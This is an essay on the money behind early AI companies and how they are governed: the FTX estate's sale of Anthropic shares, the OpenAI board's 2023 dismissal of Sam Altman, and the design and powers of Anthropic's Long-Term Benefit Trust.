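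FTX's estate sold the first 29.5 million of its Anthropic shares to about two dozen institutions for $884 million in March 2024. The largest buyer was ATIC, a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. It paid $500 million for 16,664,167 shares. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, spent nearly $100 million, and funds at the asset manager Fidelity spent more than $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The Ford Foundation also bought shares. The estate sold the remaining shares, roughly 15 million, in May and June for about $452 million to buyers including the investment firm G Squared.

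ATIC's payment works out at $30.0045 a share, exactly the price Notice.co lists for the main part of Anthropic's latest funding round. The estate therefore did not have to offer a discount to sell quickly.

Anthropic seems to have had some say over the buyers. It privately ruled out Saudi Arabia, according to a CNBC report that Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* repeated. Even so, in the court-supervised sale, more than a third of a stake that a prominent effective altruist had bought went to the government of another Gulf monarchy.

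If the estate had kept all 445.4 million shares, they would have been worth $37.0 billion at the $83 listing price, about 28 times what it received. They would have been worth $43.3 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, or $40.9 billion at the $91.88 that Infobae gives for 27 November. To receive these amounts, the estate would have had to hold every share for more than two years, pay no tax and sell such a large holding without pushing the price down.

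The estate could hardly have waited on that chance, because its job was to repay people who had lost access to their savings, and Anthropic might well have failed. The sale brought in 8% to 9% of the $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion that the court-approved plan was expected to return to creditors. Most customers were due at least 118% of the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022. Many still felt cheated, because cryptocurrency prices had risen sharply since then and the plan paid them at the old prices.

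### How small the early money became

Amazon and Google had put about $6 billion into Anthropic by mid-2024, Time reported, more than eight times the $704 million raised in its first two rounds. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and those two rounds made up only 0.5% of the total. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports that Google agreed to buy another $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's public listing.

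FTX paid $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic in 2022. At the listing price, the same sum would have bought about 0.03%.

Half of one percent still understates the importance of the early money, because Anthropic has hardly spent most of what it raised later. Thezvi noticed that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it had used only around $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. The first two rounds equal about 7% of that $10 billion. They also funded Anthropic before it had much revenue, when it could not have replaced the money by selling more subscriptions.

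Amazon and Google have influence without votes because Anthropic needs their computing power, whereas it needed nothing more from Tallinn or Bankman-Fried once it had their money. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon could also raise its stake from 14.7% to 23.8% by converting all the debt it still holds, according to Sostav.

### Did the early investors steer Anthropic or speed it up?

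Tallinn's plan to displace careless investors depended on those investors being ready to fund Anthropic. If they were, Anthropic would have raised its $124 million anyway, and his investment changed who owned the shares but did little to speed up AI. If they weren't, he displaced nobody and helped create an AI company that might otherwise have started later or much smaller. The more his investment kept careless investors out, the less it can have accelerated the company.

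A more persuasive case for Tallinn's investment is that he and the other sympathetic investors protected the founders from investors who would have pushed them towards profit. Ordinary venture capitalists might have paid the same amount but demanded more votes, more board seats and an early sale to a larger company. The sympathetic investors let the founders keep control and set up unusual arrangements such as the Trust.

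I find this more convincing than the claim that he steered the company himself. The drawback is that founders whose investors leave them free to put safety first can also decide not to.

When Tallinn asked for a pause in 2023, Anthropic could turn him down without consequence. He praised the company for choices such as holding back Claude, but the founders had made those choices, and he did not claim to have brought them about as an investor.

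The evidence that the money sped Anthropic up is stronger, above all for FTX. Its $500 million was 71% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Other investors would probably not have matched it on the same terms. According to Notice.co, investors in the Series C of May 2023 paid the same $11.2261 a share that FTX had paid a year earlier, even though ChatGPT had come out in between and set off a rush into AI. FTX's bankruptcy may have put some of them off, since a large block of shares was about to come up for sale. Still, FTX's offer was generous, since other investors took a year to match its price and its shares carried no votes. Without FTX's money, Anthropic would probably have had to train smaller models in 2022 or turn to Google sooner.

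Defenders can reply that Anthropic's founders were already among the most capable AI researchers, and that without funding for Anthropic they might have stayed at OpenAI or joined Google and sped up those companies' work instead. This is a fair point about the founders, but it doesn't apply to Bankman-Fried's $500 million, which would not have followed them to Google because Google did not need it.

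Competition also limits what any one investor can achieve. Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 partly because he did not trust Google with DeepMind's work, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they did not trust OpenAI. Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic, which now compete with each other and with OpenAI. Even if he had persuaded one of them to slow down, he would still have had to persuade the others.

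## The OpenAI board: a grant, a seat and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant that came with a seat on the board. Two directors with ties to effective altruism were on the board in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and reinstated him five days later.

### The 2017 grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI was then a small nonprofit little more than a year old. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it liked. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

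OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy made this larger proposal because it cared more about building a close relationship with the company than about what the money would fund. It reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that studied the risks without building AI. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on future policy problems.

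At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that his housemates, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy while working as researchers at OpenAI. The page also explained that Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not name those advisers and may have consulted others, but at least two of its advisers worked for the grantee. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing all this, but the disclosure only warned readers about the conflict and did not remove it.

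The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that OpenAI needed the money and thought it was really getting an endorsement from the main funder of work on AI risk. His argument looked strong in 2017, when OpenAI's backers had publicly pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130.5 million in donations. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it supplied 23% of that, so the money mattered more than Hoffman supposed.

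Outsiders can't easily tell what Karnofsky achieved with the seat. He was a director in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft, but his part in those decisions is not public. He left in 2021, the year his wife and brother-in-law co-founded Anthropic, a rival company.

### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's directors created the for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the computing power they wanted. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and came to own 49% of the for-profit arm but had no seat on the board, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there.

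The nonprofit's directors fully controlled the for-profit arm and chose their own successors. OpenAI notified every investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that the company's duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit. The mission was to build artificial general intelligence that is safe and benefits all of humanity.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. She was also a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Helen Toner joined in September 2021. She had discovered effective altruism as a student in Melbourne and worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before moving to a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to start. The existing directors had the final say over both appointments. The grant page mentions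 no right for Open Philanthropy to name a replacement for Karnofsky, though Toner joined in the year he left and is often described as his successor.

Three directors left in 2023: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Nobody replaced them, so by November the board had six members.

| Director | Main role | Known tie to effective altruism | Voted to dismiss Altman | After the crisis |
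|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None | No | Returned as chief executive, and to the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and board chair | None | No | Returned to the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None | Yes | Left the board, then the company in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None direct, but a director of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company | Yes | Stayed on the board |
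| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown | Former Open Philanthropy employee | Yes | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Entrepreneur and RAND scientist | Trustee of an effective altruist charity | Yes | Left the board |

### Five days in November

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board then had six members, so four votes would be enough to remove Altman.

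Sutskever discussed his concerns with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

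At noon on Friday 17 November, the four told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Murati became interim chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but gave no other reason and no examples.

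Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. It announced its confidence in Murati and the partnership, then privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

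OpenAI's senior managers also confronted the board. When Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the directors' duty could not be to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. In his deposition, Sutskever identified the director as Toner and recalled that she had put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but did not think OpenAI was in them.

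The directors held out through the weekend. On Sunday they told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission", and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team, and that any colleagues who wanted to come could join them.

By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. They had a financial reason to sign as well as loyalty, because Thrive had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and later testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

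OpenAI announced Altman's return on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### Was it an effective altruist coup?

Many people in Silicon Valley thought effective altruism was behind Altman's dismissal. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for nearly setting back the benefits of AI (Fortune, 2023).

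The vote count makes the simple form of this claim hard to believe. Toner and McCauley had two of the four votes needed, and the other two came from men with no known ties to the movement, one of them OpenAI's chief scientist. The plan does not seem to have begun with the effective altruists either. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever contacting her to confide his concerns. That fits his own account, although he also named D'Angelo as the director who had most likely asked him for the memo. Still, the motion would have failed without the two women's votes, so the movement's ties to the board did matter.

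The directors' stated reasons have stayed fairly consistent. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports a May 2024 interview in which Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund.

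Murati's evidence carries particular weight because she had signed the letter calling for Altman's return. She describes him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Sutskever's memo is less reliable than its length suggests, because much of it repeated what Murati had told him, and he admitted he had not checked her stories with the other people involved. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", but the board had largely not investigated further. He said the whole process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

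An outside review reached a similar view of the process. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and found that his conduct had not required the board to remove him. It said the directors had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also said the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

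That last finding counts against the coup theory, and it came from a review commissioned by the new board, which had no reason to protect the reputations of Toner and McCauley. But announcing that nobody had been fired over unsafe products also suited OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the full findings. When Toner repeated her complaints in 2024, Taylor cited the review as having settled the matter.

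Concerns about honesty and safety overlapped. In a section of his memo on GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether Kwon thought the model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal review body. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had been reviewed. If the accusation was true, Altman had been dishonest about a safety procedure. A part-time board that hears about such procedures mainly from the chief executive cannot judge whether a model is safe if it cannot believe him.

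The best evidence for the coup theory is Sutskever's testimony that, the day after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he himself was very unhappy with the idea. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

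Toner had also recently co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman had clashed with her over it. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to inappropriate for a director, and had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Her former employer was co-founded by the husband of Anthropic's president. To someone already suspicious of effective altruism, all this could easily have looked like a plan to hand OpenAI to friends.

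But a plan would have needed some preparation, and the directors had not even lined up a permanent chief executive. More likely, they had just lost their leader, feared losing their staff, and called the nearest company with both AI expertise and a reputation for caution. The personal ties probably made that call easier.

Effective altruism may have influenced how long the directors held out more than why they acted. Directors of an ordinary company would normally look for a way to back down if they heard that it was about to collapse. Toner's reply to Kwon was shocking by those standards, but it was a fair reading of OpenAI's documents, which put the mission above profit. Someone who had spent years working on the dangers of AI was more likely to take those documents literally.

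### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and keep him out, and no court overruled them. But OpenAI's value depended on its employees, who could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. Even if the directors had accepted the destruction of OpenAI, most of the employees would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them.

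The four directors won the vote by acting in secret, because they feared that Altman would talk his way out. But secrecy also made the aftermath harder to survive, since they could not consult Microsoft, prepare the staff or test their evidence on the executives. When employees asked what Altman had done, the board had no case ready. Altman, meanwhile, could call people who had worked with him for years.

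A better-prepared board might have won. It could have commissioned an inquiry before the vote, agreed on a successor and published some examples of the behaviour it objected to. Murati's doubts about Altman suggest that some senior staff could have been persuaded to support the dismissal. But even after a well-run dismissal, the directors would still have depended on employees who owned shares and on a partner that had invested billions.

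Karnofsky's seat had the same weakness. Open Philanthropy obtained it through a grant when OpenAI relied on donations, but by 2023 the company needed Microsoft's money far more than any charity's approval.

### Did the directors harm their own cause?

Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission but answer to nobody. They argue that such guardians may do too much as well as too little, and cause "double trouble" by hurting the investors and the mission at the same time. Critics usually complain only that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares will wear them down.

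Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars. Unilever then gave the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board wanted.

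The directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors when they dismissed Altman. They also left him in charge of a company with fewer people inclined to restrain him. Most of the directors who had opposed him were gone, and safety-minded researchers followed, including Sutskever and Murati, who both started rival companies. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, supported part of this account at the Musk trial. She worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024.

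Fried and Reiter admit that the directors may have had motives other than safety, but say that their argument does not depend on motives. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried added that he was not accusing the directors of being bad people or even of doing the wrong thing. Fried and Reiter disclose in their paper that Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses. They also thank Summers, who took one of the vacant OpenAI board seats, for his comments.

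The best reply is that the usual critics were right about OpenAI. The directors tried to use their power once, and within five days employees and investors had forced them to give it up. Whatever one thinks of the board's judgment, it seems to have had too little power. The investors were frightened but not ruined, and anyone who has kept a stake since November 2023 has made a lot of money.

The claim about the mission also depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Altman would still have been chief executive, and Toner might have lost her seat anyway. Safety researchers had been leaving for years before the dismissal, most notably the group that founded Anthropic. Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving in 2024, saying he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Murati had demanded Altman's return, so she is a weak example of someone driven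 out by it.

Still, by acting when they did, Toner and McCauley lost whatever influence they had, and the dismissal failed. If they had kept their seats, they could have voted on the restructuring that followed or objected when OpenAI closed its safety teams.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that a board answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, since that board would have called Microsoft first. But it might still have dismissed Altman, because directors of ordinary companies also need a chief executive who tells them the truth. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, assumed that Musk's version of the facts was true and said that a nonprofit board should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive.

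Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the trial did not settle who had been right in 2023. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits, and the nonprofit would keep a large stake. SoftBank had made some of its funding conditional on removing the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, had to approve the change. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and they cleared the final version in October 2025.

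On paper, the renamed OpenAI Foundation has great power over the company. It appoints every director and can remove any of them. It would keep a majority of the votes in board elections even if it sold all but one of its Class N shares (Anthropic's Class N shares carry no votes). Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation can then fill the empty seats with anyone it chooses. It can also block changes to the company's stated purpose and some major transactions.

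The safety powers go further than the general law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance competing interests. Under OpenAI's charter, the company's directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security matters and may not consider the stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general insisted that the committee's chair not sit on the company's board.

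When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. None of the eight came from an effective altruist organisation. Gioino writes that Altman selected this board himself, which is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo's membership, since D'Angelo had voted to fire him. But the directors who joined after the crisis knew that their predecessors had lost their seats after firing Altman.

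The Foundation also became one of the richest charities in the world on paper. The Chronicle of Philanthropy valued the Foundation's 26% stake at roughly $130 billion, and an OpenAI lawyer said at the Musk trial that it was worth about $200 billion. Schizer testified that the nonprofit should have had more, because it had given up value to Microsoft and others in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. An early round of grants came to $40.5 million, or about 0.03% of the $130 billion. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called it "an embarrassingly small amount".

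Fried and Reiter think the new structure leaves the directors almost as free to override investors as they were in 2023. They don't expect the directors to try again soon, partly because rivals have caught up with OpenAI and slowing one company would do less good. The directors also know that if they stop a project, the engineers can take it elsewhere. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might even ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if those terms made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

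## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed

According to Time, Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to developing powerful AI safely. At Anthropic, he and his co-founders tried another way of holding a company to such a promise, by giving the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a growing number of directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic employees, and a large enough group of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large that group must be, and critics began to ask whether the Trust had any real power.

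### Why a public benefit corporation was not enough

Anthropic's published case for the Trust starts from the economic concept of externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can negotiate terms that account for how it affects them, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic reasoned that the larger a company's externalities are, the worse the normal rules of corporate governance serve outsiders. It thought that AI might create larger externalities than anything before it, including economic disruption, threats to humanity and enormous health benefits, and that the law had not yet adapted.

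PBC status dealt with only part of the problem. Anthropic's directors could, for example, give safety researchers three more months to test a model even if a rival was about to release one just as good, but stockholders who disliked the delay could still elect other directors. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that PBC status gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to somebody who would consider the public interest as well as the share price.

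Anthropic did not expect its public mission and commercial success to conflict often. It argued that safety research needs frontier models, and that frontier models need revenue, so it did not want trustees involved in ordinary business decisions. The trustees would matter in rare cases with very high stakes. For example, they could make sure that Anthropic's leaders had an incentive to check new models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them from theft by foreign states, even if doing so let a rival get to market first.

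The point about externalities is sound, but it is at least as strong an argument for regulation as for a trust. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the former OpenAI directors, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that without external oversight this kind of self-regulation would "end up unenforceable". The argument also doesn't explain why five people picked by the company should speak for everyone else. Anthropic's best answer is that it had the power to change its own charter but not to pass laws.

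### From the committee of 2021 to the Trust of 2023

Anthropic's founders planned for outside control from the start. The 2021 documents for the company's first funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Donors close to effective altruism invested on those terms, though Anthropic describes the design as its own.

Anthropic spent the next two years looking for weaknesses in the plan and for people to carry it out. Several lawyers helped, and three of them, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, later gave the fullest public account of the result in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They explain there that they were the company's outside counsel, so they know the design well but are not neutral about it.

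The company also changed its official purpose. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, it promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026), and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording sounds closer to longtermism, but the phrase is too common to be strong evidence of where it came from.

Anthropic set up the Trust when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. It amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold. In the same deal, it gave Series C and later investors their own board seat.

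### Whom the trustees serve

Trustees hold property and must use it as the terms of the trust require. Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees misuse the property. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim and has no such beneficiaries. Its main asset is the Class T stock, which is worth very little as an investment but carries the right to elect directors. Besides its five voting trustees, the trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow duties keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

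The Trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public mission. They are not supposed to put safety above everything else. A trustee who wanted to shut Anthropic down to slow AI development would have trouble reconciling that with the duty to consider stockholders. On paper, OpenAI's charter has been stricter about safety decisions since 2025.

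Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They had backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. At least two had ties to effective altruism, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* pointed out. The sitting trustees elect their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first but do not need their approval. Each term lasts a year, so the trustees regularly have to decide whether their colleagues should stay.

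Under these rules, trustees can keep their seats even if they displease Amodei or others at the company, but they may lose them within a year if they displease their fellow trustees. Because no outsider picks trustees, a group that lost interest in AI safety could keep electing people who share its views.

The trustees own no equity in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, calls them "financially disinterested". They therefore lack one strong reason to side with investors, which OpenAI's employees had when they demanded Altman's return. Owning no equity doesn't rule out other ties, such as friendships with the founders or a shared funder.

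### What the trustees can do

At first the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number rose to two in July 2024 and to three that November. Much of what outsiders know about these steps comes from the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the company's certificate from the state of Delaware in 2024 and described it in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A commenter on the forum copy quoted the clause that governs the final step. It set a deadline of 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Since the final step came in November 2024, the board must have made that finding around March 2024.

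Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the Trust's power. It wanted time to correct mistakes, and it thought that young companies work best with few people in charge, while larger ones affect the world more and need more checks. Linking the last step to fundraising suits the second reason, since a company that has raised billions is probably building powerful models. It suits the first less well, because Anthropic raised money so fast that the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board two and a half years before the deadline, with very little experience of using its power. The Trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024.

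Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. For example, it has to tell them five days before a transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted he did not know how much trouble that would cause. A September 2026 version of the certificate also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

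The right to notice does not give the Trust a veto. The pseudonymous forum writer loops presumes, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), that notice is meant to let the Trust act through its directors before it is too late. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Going by the certificate, it could do so only if its directors agreed with the trustees and had the votes. Five days is also a short time to understand a large transaction and find replacements for directors who won't object to it.

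The trustees need to know what is happening inside Anthropic to do any of this well. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding unreasonable effort that clearly outweighs the benefit to the Trust.

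Those two grounds seem fair, but the lawyers give them as examples, so there may be others. A bigger difficulty is that the trustees have to know what to ask for. Even OpenAI's directors relied on Altman for much of what they knew, and Anthropic's trustees are further removed from management because they do not sit on the board.

### Could the Trust remove Dario Amodei?

In late 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", even once it had appointed three of the five directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the 2026 prospectus did not add a direct power to remove them.

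The statement is correct but omits an obvious workaround. Trustees with the right to fill three of five seats could ask their directors to dismiss Amodei, remove any who refused, and elect others who would do it. The trustees would need to find willing candidates, and the new directors could not simply follow orders, because they would owe duties to the company and its stockholders. The process would be slow and very public. But the Trust was created to give outsiders influence over the people who run Anthropic, and it would have little influence if its directors could never replace those people.

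Another rule may have limited the power of the Trust's directors. As loops notes, some versions of the certificate from before September 2026 required certain decisions to be supported by either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the board. The Trust's three directors would have made up only 60% of a five-member board, so they would have needed one more vote for these decisions. The decisions were listed in an investors' agreement that Anthropic had not published, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive.

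After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, many investors and customers contacted Israel to ask whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Amodei was more cautious, telling Time that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen".

He had a point, because the four people who dismissed Altman answered to nobody, whereas Anthropic's stockholders elect some of the directors, who can object to a decision. The trustees hold the Trust's power, but the directors, who are different people, would have to use it, so a plan to remove Amodei would need the support of both groups.

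Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI on policy and spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that the founders cared about keeping the company stable. She could still imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening there. Her answer is more convincing than Israel's, because a board that tried to remove Amodei would face the same trouble as the one that removed Altman. The staff could leave, and Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for computing power.

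The comparison also shows that Anthropic was trying to reassure both customers, who wanted to hear that no group of idealists could upset the company overnight, and people worried about AI, who wanted to hear that outsiders could stop it from acting recklessly. Anything that makes the Trust more reassuring to customers, such as its distance from daily management, makes it less reassuring to people worried about AI.

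### Changing the Trust without the trustees

Anthropic's stockholders have a legal way to overrule the Trust. Morley and colleagues describe three routes for making important changes to it:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the Trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees could otherwise rewrite their own rules with the help of directors they had chosen.
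- A supermajority of the stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic calls the last of these a "failsafe". It saw the Trust as an experiment and said that such designs are rarely right on the first try. It also wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo once the stakes were high, so the required supermajority rises over time. The lawyers add that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees.

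In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the failsafe, which lets a supermajority of stockholders remove the trustees' power, might leave the trustees with no real independence. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority required, and a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it easily. Even if stockholders never used the failsafe, trustees who knew they could might never do anything stockholders disliked.

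He also argued that Anthropic could publish a percentage with almost no downside, so its silence probably meant it was hiding terms that would look bad. One commenter on the post went further, saying that few such governance arrangements work well in practice. The commenter thought people should assume this one doesn't either until they see strong evidence that it does, even if such evidence is hard for a company to provide.

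### The thresholds in the certificate

Amending Anthropic's certificate of incorporation to change the Trust's rights requires approval from the stockholders and from at least 75% of the board. The stockholders approve an amendment if the founders, the holders of Series A shares, and the holders of other voting preferred stock each agree, or if a very large share of all votes supports it, regardless of who holds them. The required percentages rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

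Neither count includes non-voting shares, so both exclude Amazon and Google, the investors Stein-Perlman worried about most. The total also excludes the Trust's own Class T stock.

Anthropic has not published a full list of who held voting shares before the listing, so this example uses an invented company to show how the rules work. Suppose the company has 100 votes. The founders hold 40, Series A investors 10, other preferred stockholders 30, and employees and other common stockholders 20. The table gives the smallest number of votes that would be enough.

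| Who must agree | Votes held | Rule before November 2025 | Votes needed | Rule from November 2025 | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | More than half | 21 | At least 75% | 30 |
| Series A investors | 10 | More than half | 6 | At least half | 5 |
| Other voting preferred stock | 30 | More than half | 16 | At least 75% | 23 |
| **Total if the three groups agree** | | | **43** | | **58** |
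| **Alternative: any stockholders** | 100 | At least 75% | **75** | At least 85% | **85** |

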